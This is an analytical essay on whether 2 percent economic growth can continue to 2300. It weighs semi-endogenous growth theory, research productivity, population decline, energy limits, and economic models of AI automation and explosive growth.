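Statistical forecasts of growth to 2300 mostly assume that the frontier economy will keep returning to its past average growth rate, without explaining why it should. Economists have looked for an explanation for decades, and the one that best fits the evidence implies that 2 percent growth will fade unless AI or something else replaces continual growth in the number of human researchers.

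### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

Most modern theories of growth build on the economist Paul Romer's 1990 point that any number of factories can use the same design for a solar panel, while only one factory can use a given machine at a time. An economy that doubles its workers and machines can double its output by copying every factory, without any new ideas. If it also improves its technology, output more than doubles, and people become richer on average. Long-run growth in income per person therefore depends on how fast people find new ideas.

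Semi-endogenous growth theory relates that speed to the number of people looking. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, gives a version in which the stock of ideas, A, grows each year at the rate

g = α × N^λ / A^β

where N is the number of people looking for ideas and α is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and less than 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When it is above zero, each further 1 percent improvement takes more research than the last. Income per person rises in proportion to A.

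If growth is constant, N^λ / A^β must be constant too, so its top and bottom must grow at the same rate. When the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λ × n and the bottom at β × g. Setting these equal gives

g = (λ / β) × n

Long-run growth in income per person is therefore proportional to growth in the number of researchers. If that number stops growing, income keeps rising, but ever more slowly.

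### How much harder ideas have become

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort had risen substantially while progress per researcher had fallen sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports their general finding that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews this work alongside other studies and reaches a similar conclusion.

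Jones takes two possible sets of values from these case studies: β of about 3 with λ equal to 1, or β of about 2 with λ equal to 3/4. Both make λ / β roughly one-third. Doubling every 13 years is growth of 5.5 percent a year, and a third of that is 1.8 percent, close to the actual growth of American incomes.

With the same values, and without a takeoff, income growth of 2 percent a year until 2300 would require 2 million to 12 million times as many researchers as today. Even 1 percent growth, the bottom of the band, would require roughly 1,400 to 3,600 times as many. If one person in a thousand does research now, that would be about 1.4 to 3.6 times as many researchers as there are people alive today.

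Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the benchmark behind these results. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, but 1 percent of a large economy is a bigger gain than 1 percent of a small one. Ideas might not look harder to find if they were measured by absolute gains. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but the percentage benchmark is the relevant one here because the no-takeoff scenario concerns percentage growth.

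The forecaster Eli Lifland makes two other objections in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. The first is that research may have diminishing returns within one approach until a new approach makes discoveries easy again, as deep learning did in AI. But measures of the whole economy should already include the gains from new fields. Lifland also suspects that official statistics miss much of the value of the internet and software. He accepts MacAskill's figure that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, but thinks true productivity growth may have risen 5-fold to 50-fold. This seems too much to attribute to measurement error, because a fivefold rise from even 1 percent would mean that incomes were doubling every 14 years without economists noticing.

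### The knife-edge problem

In an older family of theories, β is exactly zero. A constant number of researchers then produces constant growth forever, which would make 2 percent a natural default. But if β is even slightly above zero, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly below, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite. These theories don't explain why β should be exactly zero.

Economists call this a knife-edge condition. Davidson cites a 2007 proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models needs such a condition to produce steady growth. In semi-endogenous theory, the condition is that the population keeps growing at a constant rate.

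For a forecast that ends in 2300, β only has to be close to zero. If growth starts at 2 percent and the number of researchers stays constant, the equation keeps growth between 1 and 3 percent until 2300 for any β from about −0.06 to 0.18. The estimates of 2 and 3 are far above that range.

Pietro Peretto's 2020 paper *Robust Endogenous Growth* tried to avoid the problem. In his model, research would make growth accelerate if the number of firms stayed fixed. But faster growth attracts new firms, which spread the research effort more thinly, and market incentives bring in just enough of them to keep growth constant. Davidson points out that the model, oddly, implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, although many industries have become more concentrated. It also implies that a government could make output infinite in finite time by banning new firms, so the freedom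 to start a company would be an enormous market failure.

Davidson still concluded from the model that some balancing pressure might hold growth steady, even if it isn't the one Peretto proposed. The economists Oded Galor and David Weil suggested another, in which faster growth leads people to have fewer children, which slows growth again. Overall, Davidson thought it about 75 percent likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the recent past.

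### Why growth stopped accelerating

This theory can also explain why growth accelerated for so long and then stopped accelerating. Economists call an input accumulable if its quantity rises when output rises. Machines are accumulable because a richer economy can afford more of them. For most of history people were too, because more food allowed more children to survive. This drove the feedback loop between population and ideas that made growth accelerate.

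In developed countries, the loop ended around 1880 with the demographic transition, in which families became smaller as incomes rose. Higher output now made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Machines and technology could still accumulate, but Davidson finds that their combined effect is too weak to overcome the growing difficulty of research. Growth in the leading economies then settled at a rate that depended on how fast the number of researchers was rising.

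A theory that explains growth both before and during the last 150 years deserves more weight than one that explains only the last 150, although economists designed these models knowing the historical pattern. Such a theory also suggests that the past century's steady growth is temporary, because the number of researchers grew much faster than the population. That can't continue once a large share of people do research.

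### A population that stops growing

Rennert and colleagues project a median population of 7.5 billion in 2300, slightly fewer people than today, with a 90 percent interval from 2.8 to 20.5 billion. Even if the population reached 20.5 billion, it would have grown by only 0.3 percent a year. By the equation above, that would support income growth of about 0.1 percent a year. Almost all growth within the band would therefore have to come from a larger share of people doing research, or from making each researcher more productive.

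A falling population is worse for growth than a constant one. Women need to have slightly more than two children on average to keep a population constant. In the 2019 United Nations figures that Jones used, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. For the world as a whole, Dean Spears gave a figure of 2.3 and falling on the podcast Clearer Thinking, but in Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argues that 2023 was probably the first year in history in which world fertility was below replacement.

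Jones put a shrinking population into the equation for new ideas. With a constant population, living standards rise without limit, but ever more slowly. If the population falls by a constant percentage each year, living standards approach a ceiling as the population approaches zero. He calls this the Empty Planet result. In his example, productivity initially grows at 1 percent a year while the population falls by 1 percent a year, and income levels off at 60 to 90 percent above its current level. His formula implies that annual growth would halve within about 20 to 30 years. Even with β at zero, the assumption most favourable to growth, income would level off at 170 percent above its current level.

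Jones argues that although a shrinking population leaves more machines and buildings for each person, they wear out too quickly to make up for the missing ideas. Capital wears out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent a year at most.

### Forecasts of a long stagnation

Hanson, who once predicted that the economy would soon double every few weeks, now expects a pause in innovation lasting centuries. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he assumes that innovation is proportional to economic activity and that the world economy grows for another 30 years, then shrinks for ever. If a growing economy doubles every D years and a shrinking one halves every H years, the growing one needs

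T = D × log2(1 + H / D)

years to produce as much as the shrinking one ever will. Hanson takes D as 24 years. If women have 1.48 children on average, H is 60 years and T is 43. The world would then see only as much further innovation as another 73 years of normal growth would bring. Other fertility rates give him a range of roughly 60 to 90 years.

A reader of another Hanson post, *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, objected that innovation would only slow down, since the remaining people would still have ideas. That is true at any given date, but it doesn't support the no-takeoff future, because growth would fall below its historical range long before it reached zero.

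The population projections are a better reason for doubt. If world population peaked at 10 billion around 2055 and then halved every 60 years, only about 0.6 billion people would be left in 2300. Halving every 120 years would leave 2.4 billion. Both figures are below the 90 percent interval of Rennert and colleagues, so such a long decline is very unlikely under their projection. That projection may be too optimistic, since very low fertility has not yet reversed itself in any large country.

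Hanson does expect a recovery. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he predicts that closed communities with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, will eventually replace the shrinking majority. Jones mentions the same possibility and cites fertility above seven children per woman among ultraorthodox Jews in Israel. A community of one million with that fertility could pass eight billion in a little over two centuries, if nobody left and family size never fell. By then, growth would have been below the band for generations. Hanson also doubts that such communities would value innovation much.

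MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* gives a 35 percent chance of stagnation this century, meaning that growth slows for reasons other than a global catastrophe. Lifland gives it 5 percent, as does the combined forecast of five members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about AI. Lifland thinks transformative AI by 2100 is about 80 percent likely, and he reads MacAskill's figures as implying about 33 percent.

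Without transformative AI, the two estimates are much closer. MacAskill's figures imply a 52 percent chance of stagnation by 2100, and Lifland's imply 25 percent. If the yearly risk stayed the same until 2300, these chances would rise to about 93 and 64 percent. MacAskill suggests that stagnation would have an expected length of over 1,000 years. Lifland suggests about 600, partly because a single country could end it by restarting progress. But even one century of stagnation would be enough to rule out steady growth until 2300.

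### Untapped researchers

The most common reply is that the world wastes most of its talent, as the economist Samuel Kortum argues in response to Jones in slides from the Hoover Institution. Many people who could contribute new ideas live in countries where they have little chance of becoming researchers, and discrimination keeps others out of research.

Using more of this talent would raise income substantially, but only once. With λ / β at one-third, ten times as many researchers would eventually make people about 2.2 times as rich as they would otherwise have been, which is equivalent to 39 years of growth at 2 percent. A hundred times as many researchers would be equivalent to 77 years. Kortum recognises that these gains are one-off and says they push the problem further into the future. The Center for Global Development likewise expects less discrimination and more focus on innovation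 to extend the era of rapid progress, but thinks growth will probably decline eventually.

These gains could keep growth in the band until 2100, and perhaps for some decades after. They are much too small to keep it there for 274 years, unless research gets harder far more slowly than Bloom and colleagues found.

### Energy, heat and atoms

Physical limits also rule out endless growth, but most of them are too distant to matter by 2300. Karnofsky's calculation about atoms is for 8,200 years from now, when the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. By 2300, annual growth of 2 percent would multiply income per person by only 227.

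Energy sets an earlier limit. Murphy notes in *Limits to economic growth* that world energy use has grown by 2 to 3 percent a year for the past century. He assumes a rate of 2.3 percent, which multiplies energy use by ten each century. At that rate, energy use would rise from 18 terawatts today to 100 in 2100 and 1,000 in 2200. In just over 400 years, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At about the same time, waste heat would bring the planet's surface to the boiling point of water, because nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat.

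The problems would begin well before that. Murphy's extrapolation reaches 10,000 terawatts in 2300, when his formula gives about 5 degrees of warming from waste heat alone. But his growth rate comes from a time when the population was rising fast, and he doesn't expect that rate to continue. The table applies the same formula to a constant population whose income grows by 2 percent a year.

| Energy per unit of output in 2300 | Energy use in 2300 | Warming from waste heat |
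|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 4,100 terawatts | 2.1 °C |
| One-third of today's | 1,400 terawatts | 0.7 °C |
| One-tenth of today's | 410 terawatts | 0.2 °C |

Energy per unit of output has been falling by about 1 percent a year. If that continued, it would fall to about one-fifteenth of today's level by 2300. Murphy doubts that efficiency can improve that much, since electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. Even so, heat doesn't prevent 2 percent growth before 2300 in any of these cases, although the first would be very unpleasant.

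Energy supply could be a problem sooner. Murphy expects growth in fossil fuels to end within decades, and thinks total energy use may then peak and decline. Whether it does depends on how well solar, nuclear and other sources can replace fossil fuels, which thermodynamics alone can't tell us. The highest figure in the table is only about 2 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) also puts the thermodynamic limit less than 400 years away. It combines this estimate with much more speculative ideas, including that humanity may be living in a simulation, so it adds little to Murphy's case.

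Many people object that value doesn't have to depend on energy use. A better novel or medical diagnosis can be worth more without using more energy. Murphy grants this but thinks it can't sustain growth indefinitely. Suppose physical goods make up half the economy when their production stops growing. If the economy still grows tenfold each century, they make up 5 percent of it after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and energy would become almost free relative to income, which he finds absurd because their supply is limited and people can't live without them.

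His conclusion is too strong for a period of this length. A good's share of spending can fall without its price falling. If a person eats the same food at the same price while their income rises 200-fold, food's share of their spending falls 200-fold. Competition for scarce land or materials could raise their prices and keep their share of spending high, which would slow growth. If half of all spending stayed on things whose quantity couldn't increase, the other half would have to grow by 4 percent a year to give 2 percent overall.

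In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky answers the same objection by considering how good life would have to become. After roughly 10,000 years of 2 percent growth, every atom in the galaxy would have to support a year of life billions of times better than one made up entirely of the best moments anyone has known. The argument is persuasive over 10,000 years but weak over 274 years. The growing difficulty of research is a much more immediate obstacle to growth than physical limits.

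### Faster growth without AI

Almost three centuries is also long enough for another technology to speed up growth. Brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software in enough detail to reproduce how it works, would probably have the largest effect. If researchers could run on computers, a richer economy could buy more computers and so have more researchers, which would restart the loop that broke around 1880. Karnofsky thinks such "digital people" could make the economy double every year or even faster.

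An emulation that could do a person's work at no greater cost would meet the definition of AGI, even if nobody understood how its intelligence worked. If an estimate of when AGI will arrive already includes emulation, adding emulation separately would count it twice.

Biology offers slower routes. Lifland thinks human cloning and genetic enhancement are already feasible or close to it, and that taboos are the main reason people don't use them. He expects that if growth began to fail, some country would try them in the hope of becoming a world power. Hanson also mentions longer lives and artificial wombs, but warns that inventors would have to make any of these cheap and practical before the pause begins.

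These methods would add researchers or make them more able, but children would still take decades to grow up. A tenfold increase in effective research would again make people only about 2.2 times as rich in the long run. Biological methods are therefore more likely to help keep growth within the band than to push it far above it.

### How much probability steady growth loses

Based on the growth record alone, the chance that the trend stays between 1 and 3 percent until 2300 is somewhat less than 60 percent. Theory should lower that estimate considerably. The table starts with the 75 percent probability Davidson gives to the view that population growth explains steady growth. The other inputs, including a 10 percent chance of collapse, are rough judgements, and all of them assume that AI never becomes transformative.

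| Outcome by 2300 | If population growth explains steady growth | If something else does | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting growth below 1 percent | 78 percent | 30 percent | 59 percent |
| Growth stays at 1 to 3 percent | 15 percent | 60 percent | 24 percent |
| Lasting growth above 3 percent | 7 percent | 10 percent | 7 percent |
| Collapse | – | – | 10 percent |

*The two middle columns assume that no collapse occurs.*

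The 15 percent allows for the chance that research gets harder more slowly than it seems to, or that fertility recovers and biology supplies many more capable researchers. Weighting the population theory at 50 percent instead of 75 would raise the chance of steady growth from 24 to 34 percent. So even if AI never transforms the economy, growth at historical rates until 2300 has only about a one in four to one in three chance, and the most likely alternative is a long slowdown.

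## Why capable AI might not speed up growth tenfold

Without capable AI, growth of 2 percent a year will probably fade as the number of researchers stops rising. AI that could do a researcher's work would remove that obstacle, and in most growth models it would greatly accelerate growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) note that a slightly modified textbook model produces explosive growth from ordinary-looking numbers. They still think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because the real economy differs from the model in important ways.

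### An economy that builds its own workers

In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. A second laptop helps an office worker much less than the first. If machines can do everything that workers do, this limit disappears, because a richer economy can build the labour needed to operate its new machines. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much.

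Growth in such an economy is a matter of simple accounting. Let Y be output and K the capital stock, which includes the machines that do the work. If people invest a share s of output, and a share δ of the capital wears out each year, output grows at the rate

g = s × (Y / K) − δ

Suppose people invest 25 percent of output, the capital stock is worth three years' output, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. Growth is then 3.3 percent a year, just above the top of the historical band. For growth to reach 30 percent, annual output per unit of capital would have to rise from 0.33 to 1.4, which means machines would produce output worth their own cost in under nine months. Replacing every worker therefore isn't enough unless the machines are also very cheap for what they produce or technology improves quickly.

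Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how cheap they would have to be. Their model contains ordinary capital, AI workers that do a person's job, and no other technical progress. If depreciation is small, growth exceeds 30 percent when an AI worker costs less than

s^(10/7) × $150,000

They estimate the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of AI chips and a best guess at the computing power of the human brain. An economy that invests 20 percent of its output would just meet the condition. The table applies their formula to the example above, with 25 percent investment and 5 percent depreciation.

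| Cost of one AI worker | Output per unit of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 33 percent |
| $50,000 | 0.65 | 11 percent |
| $150,000 | 0.30 | 2.5 percent |

A tenfold difference in cost separates a takeoff from ordinary growth, and a guess about the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by that much. The estimate also assumes that AI software uses its hardware as efficiently as the brain does. Chips also lose value quickly. If AI hardware lost a quarter of its value each year, growth in the top row would fall to about 19 percent. But these doubts matter most in the near future, because Erdil and Besiroglu assume constant chip prices, and even a slow fall in prices would move an economy up the table long before 2300.

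### Machines that do research

AI workers could also do research. Davidson argues that this could restart the loop between population and ideas, with AI systems in place of extra people. In a literature review, Trammell and Korinek describe the two effects of AI as letting capital "self-replicate" and "self-improve".

The feedback loop between output and AI continues even though ideas are getting harder to find. By Bloom and colleagues' estimates, doubling research eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. If doubling the number of machines and AI workers also doubles output with existing technology, output rises 2.5-fold in total. That pays for more than twice as many machines, so growth accelerates. It would still accelerate if doubling the machines and AI workers raised output only 1.7-fold before any new ideas.

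Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that these results depend on a knife-edge assumption, because growth eventually fades if doubling the inputs yields slightly less than double the output. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of infinite output, but a weak reason to expect growth to stay near 2 percent. If technology stood still and output rose only in proportion to K^0.9, where K is the capital stock, growth that started at 33 percent would still be about 19 percent after the capital stock had grown a hundredfold.

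The same essay cites work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. In 130 years of American data, that amount changed only once, around 1930, after electricity had spread. The essay therefore predicts that AI will speed up growth dramatically for a time, though not to 30 percent a year for long. But Philippon's pattern also counts against growth continuing at historical rates for centuries. If income rises by a fixed amount each year, a growth rate that starts at 2 percent falls to 1 percent after 50 years.

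### Tasks that only people can do

The models above assume that machines can do everything. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines what happens if they can't. It starts from the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while spending moves to services that are hard to improve. Growth may therefore depend less on what an economy does well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve.

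How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose output requires two equally important tasks, in amounts x and y, with an elasticity of 0.5. Output is then

Y = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

Suppose x and y are the amounts done of two tasks, and output is 1 when both are 1. If machines raise x to 10, output rises only to 1.8, and it can't exceed 2 however large x gets. But the workers who did the first task can move to the second. If they do, y doubles and the limit on output rises to 4.

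The table extends this calculation to other shares of tasks. The last two columns show how many years the largest possible gain could sustain growth at 30 percent or at 2 percent.

| Tasks only people can do | Largest rise in output if workers stay put | Largest rise if workers move | Years of 30 percent growth | Years of 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2-fold | 4-fold | 5 | 70 |
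| 25 percent | 4-fold | 16-fold | 11 | 140 |
| 10 percent | 10-fold | 100-fold | 18 | 233 |
| 1 percent | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 35 | 465 |

A bottleneck of this kind limits how far output can rise but does little to determine how fast it rises. If people remain necessary for a tenth of all tasks, automating the rest could produce 18 years of explosive growth or more than two centuries of ordinary growth, depending on the pace of automation.

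The results also depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Automating half of all tasks could raise output up to 32-fold if the elasticity is 0.8, but only 2.5-fold if it is 0.25. Above 1, there is no limit, because people can buy more of what machines make and do without the rest. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this kind of model to the American economy. They find that the productivity of capital has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of labour and of production in general. They argue that automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from workers, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. They conclude that the tasks still left to people, which they call weak links, restrain explosive growth.

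*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, by Dominic Coey, discusses a paper whose model implies that output would be only 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey objects that the model contains nothing specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. Even if the results are right, they imply only a delay, and an explosion in 2150 would still mean that growth had not continued at historical rates for centuries.

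Other models predict much faster growth. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review, finds that growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, though, automating 30 percent of tasks can at most double output, which equals about four years of growth at 20 percent. Growth would stay that fast only if automation also continued rapidly.

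### The pace of automation

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether growth would rise at least tenfold for at least a decade if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent. Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent, with most of that probability near the low end of explosive growth.

Clancy's main argument, like Jones's, is that a century of automation hasn't sped up growth. Cranes and containers replaced dockworkers, and electronic computers replaced people who calculated by hand. In principle, firms could have built any number of these machines, and the displaced workers could take other jobs. As wages rose, firms also had more incentive to automate the remaining work.

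He explains the steady growth with a simple model, based on the work of Aghion and his co-authors. Inventing new technology requires many tasks, all of them necessary. Each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks, which leaves about 1 percent more people for each of the others. But each task also takes 1 percent more work than the year before, because inventing gets harder. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2 percent.

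In the simplest version of this model, where inventions get harder in proportion to the progress already made, the sustained growth rate is twice the rate at which machines take over the tasks people still do. Growth of 1 to 3 percent a year requires machines to take over 0.5 to 1.5 percent of these remaining tasks each year. Growth of 20 percent requires 10 percent a year, which would halve the remaining tasks every six or seven years. If machines took over 1 percent a year, people would still do about 6 percent of today's tasks in 2300. Steady growth until then is therefore arithmetically possible, but only if automation never speeds up much.

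Besiroglu expects automation to speed up for two reasons. First, past machines each automated a small part of production and often required firms to reorganise around them, while a general AI could take over many tasks at once. Second, engineers had to design each earlier machine, but much of the progress in AI comes from adding computing power, which money can buy. He expects computing power to grow from enough to automate 20 percent of tasks to enough to automate 90 percent within a few decades.

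He also argues that a difficult bottleneck could make the eventual jump in output larger. If one last task holds back an economy with almost unlimited capacity everywhere else, automating that task releases all the suppressed output at once. Firms would have a strong incentive to automate it, because prices would be high wherever human labour was still needed.

Besiroglu's argument is more convincing about the very long run. Clancy's evidence shows that partial automation at the historical pace doesn't speed up growth, but it includes no case of machines that could do most of a person's work. Clancy's objection is stronger for the next few decades, when firms may well adopt AI as gradually as they adopted earlier technologies. On the wider disagreement, Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) still finds the two groups far apart, and suggests that their starting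 beliefs may be the reason.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy by 2030. Without AI, the economy in their model grows by 2 percent a year. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company.

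| Scenario | What AI does by 2030 | Output in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Has effects similar in size to those of the internet | 1.6 percent higher |
| Substantial | Could do half of knowledge work, but firms use it for much less | 8.3 percent higher |
| Extreme | Outperforms people at most knowledge work and does almost half of it | 32 percent higher |

Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* lists the size of the economy in three cases as $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion, at 2025 prices. In the extreme case, growth reaches 15 percent a year, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed.

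The substantial scenario shows why impressive AI can have a moderate effect. AI affects 30 percent of the work that people do, firms use it for 40 percent of that, and it cuts costs by about 36 percent wherever they use it. Labour makes up 60 percent of all costs. Multiplying these figures (the model counts a 36 percent cut as 0.45, on a logarithmic scale) gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

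so total factor productivity rises by only about 3 percent. Output rises by more than that, because firms also install extra capital to do the automated work.

Automated research adds little to the stock of ideas, because research still depends on physical tasks that people do and new ideas take decades to build up. In the extreme scenario, the stock is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI, and the extra research would eventually raise it by about 10 percent. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound because the model omits some of the ways research could speed up automation itself.

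The model uses an elasticity of 0.5 and leaves out robots, which is largely why it stops in 2030. It therefore can't show whether growth of 15 percent would last. If AI took over nearly all knowledge work but people still had to do all physical work, growth would slow again once the change was complete. If capable robots followed within a few years, growth might not slow. Growth of 15 percent is below the threshold for transformative AI, but a generation of growth at that rate would still rule out the no-takeoff scenario.

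### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas expect AI to become far more capable and say that an explosion in capabilities has already begun, but they doubt that it will soon cause explosive growth in output. For the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline than double digits, though they don't present it as a forecast. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Moll has also bet money on the near-term claim, under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

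One way to choose a growth rate is to think first about how rich a country would become. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, which would be an enormous change for a rich country. At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. At 30 percent, it would be 51 times as rich after 15 years.

Double-digit growth, they argue, requires five conditions to hold together:

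- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap.
- Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks and similar incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

These conditions make a takeoff by 2040 look unlikely. But to avoid a takeoff altogether, at least one of them must fail in every decade until about 2300. Some are much more likely than others to fail for that long.

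Firms took about fifty years to reorganise around electricity, and they could be just as slow with AI. Laws could slow them further. Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation a serious obstacle, but point out that stopping explosive growth would generally require lasting agreement among all countries. As training AI became cheaper, more people would be able to do it, and all of them would have to obey the rules. A country that refused to automate would fall rapidly behind one that automated. Slow adoption could plausibly delay a takeoff by fifty years, but it could hardly delay one by 274 years without the kind of worldwide ban that Bostrom calls relinquishment.

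**Spending on what AI makes.** This condition could go unmet for much longer. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that spending will move to what he calls the relational sector, where part of a product's value comes from the particular person who provides it. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet customers in Washington, DC, still pay for baristas who earn $17.47 an hour plus tips.

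Suppose people initially spend half their income on machine-made goods and half on human services, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If the supply of machine-made goods grows by 30 percent a year and the supply of human services stays constant, total output at first grows by about 15 percent a year. After nine years there are ten times as many machine-made goods, but their prices have fallen so far that they account for only 9 percent of spending, and total growth has dropped below 3 percent a year.

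Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such objections may not take seriously enough what it would mean for AI to substitute flexibly for people. Their reply is convincing for services like preparing a tax return or reading an X-ray, where the buyer wants a result. It is less convincing where the buyer wants a person to provide the service, because a more capable AI is still not a person. Tastes might change, though, especially among people who grow up with AI companions and teachers.

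But a lasting preference for human services would probably lead to a short boom and then stagnation in measured output, rather than steady growth of 2 percent. In the example, growth falls through the historical range in a few years and continues towards zero, unless human services themselves keep improving. People's lives could still go on getting better in ways the statistics miss.

Scarce land and energy also belong under this condition, since people would spend more on them as other things became cheap. They limit the economy's size more than its growth rate. Limits on energy and heat would still allow income to rise 227-fold, so physical limits might end a takeoff but would not prevent one, although building enough power stations could delay it.

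**Buyers and investment.** *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, also by Imas, describes an argument from the writers Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford that workers are also customers, so an economy that replaces them may have nobody left to buy what it makes. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* also includes lower growth among the possible effects of AI in economists' models.

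This could cause a severe slump, but probably not a permanent one. The income from the machines still goes to somebody, and a government can tax and redistribute it. If the owners invest it, growth rises. In the first example above, investing 50 percent of output instead of 25 would raise growth from 3.3 to 11.7 percent. Investment could also fall, since people who expect to be very rich soon have less reason to save. But even if they invested only 10 percent of output, growth with $15,000 AI workers would be about 10 percent a year.

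**Destruction of value.** Damage from cyberattacks has the same effect in the growth equation as machines wearing out faster. To reduce growth from 33 percent to 3, attackers would have to destroy another 30 percent of the capital stock every year. Damage from AI-driven attacks would have to stay almost exactly as large as the gains to hold growth inside the band for centuries. A lasting recovery or a collapse seems much more likely.

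**Automated research.** This condition may not be necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's model reaches 33 percent growth with no technical progress beyond the AI workers themselves, if those workers are cheap enough. If they cost $50,000 or more, research matters a great deal, and so does the time that experiments take. Adding AI scientists to analyse the data would not shorten a drug trial that follows patients for ten years. Better simulations and robots would remove many such delays, but perhaps not all.

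### What could hold until 2300

Most of these obstacles are reasons to think a takeoff will come later than AI companies expect. Only a preference for human work and an effective worldwide limit on automation look capable of lasting for centuries. To keep growth within the band, either one would have to slow the spread of AI without bringing growth close to zero.

Gradual automation would make steady growth more likely than it would be without AI, because AI could supply the growth in research that the human population can't. If machines took over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, they could make up for the shortage of human researchers without causing explosive growth. This is probably the most plausible way for growth to stay near 2 percent until 2300, but it requires firms to forgo large profits for generations, or AI to improve far more slowly than it has.

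Even if a takeoff is unlikely in any 15 years, it can become much more likely over centuries. Suppose Moll and Imas's "extremely unlikely" means a 5 percent chance of a takeoff in any 15 years. If that chance stayed the same, the probability of reaching 2300 without one would be 39 percent. At 2 percent, it would be 69 percent. Both figures include futures in which growth fades, so the probability that growth continues at historical rates would be lower.

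The chance of a takeoff could rise as chips get cheaper and robots improve. But if capable AI had existed for a century without a takeoff, that would be good evidence that the obstacle was lasting, and a takeoff in the following 15 years would be less likely.

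## Arguments that human-level AI is impossible or very distant

A takeoff requires AGI or something close to it, and some researchers argue that people will never build it, or not for a very long time. The most sweeping of these arguments have the least support, and the better ones mostly concern the next few decades or the methods AI companies use today.

### The claim that no computer can model a mind

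The philosopher Barry Smith and his co-author Jobst Landgrebe have argued since 2019 that no machine will ever achieve AGI, most recently in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Their argument has three premises:

- Intelligence comes from a complex system, namely the human body in its natural and social surroundings. Such a system never settles into equilibrium, and even the range of its possible states keeps changing.
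- Mathematics can describe a complex system only partly, approximately and for limited purposes.
- A computer can only run algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.

If all three are true, no program can reproduce what people do, however fast the hardware.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one very long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a bet, a gambler's wealth rises by 50 percent or falls by 40 percent, with equal probability. Averaged over all gamblers, wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a gain and a loss together leave a gambler with 90 percent of the original sum, so a typical gambler loses about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with $1,000 have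 about $131,500 on average, but the typical gambler has about $5.

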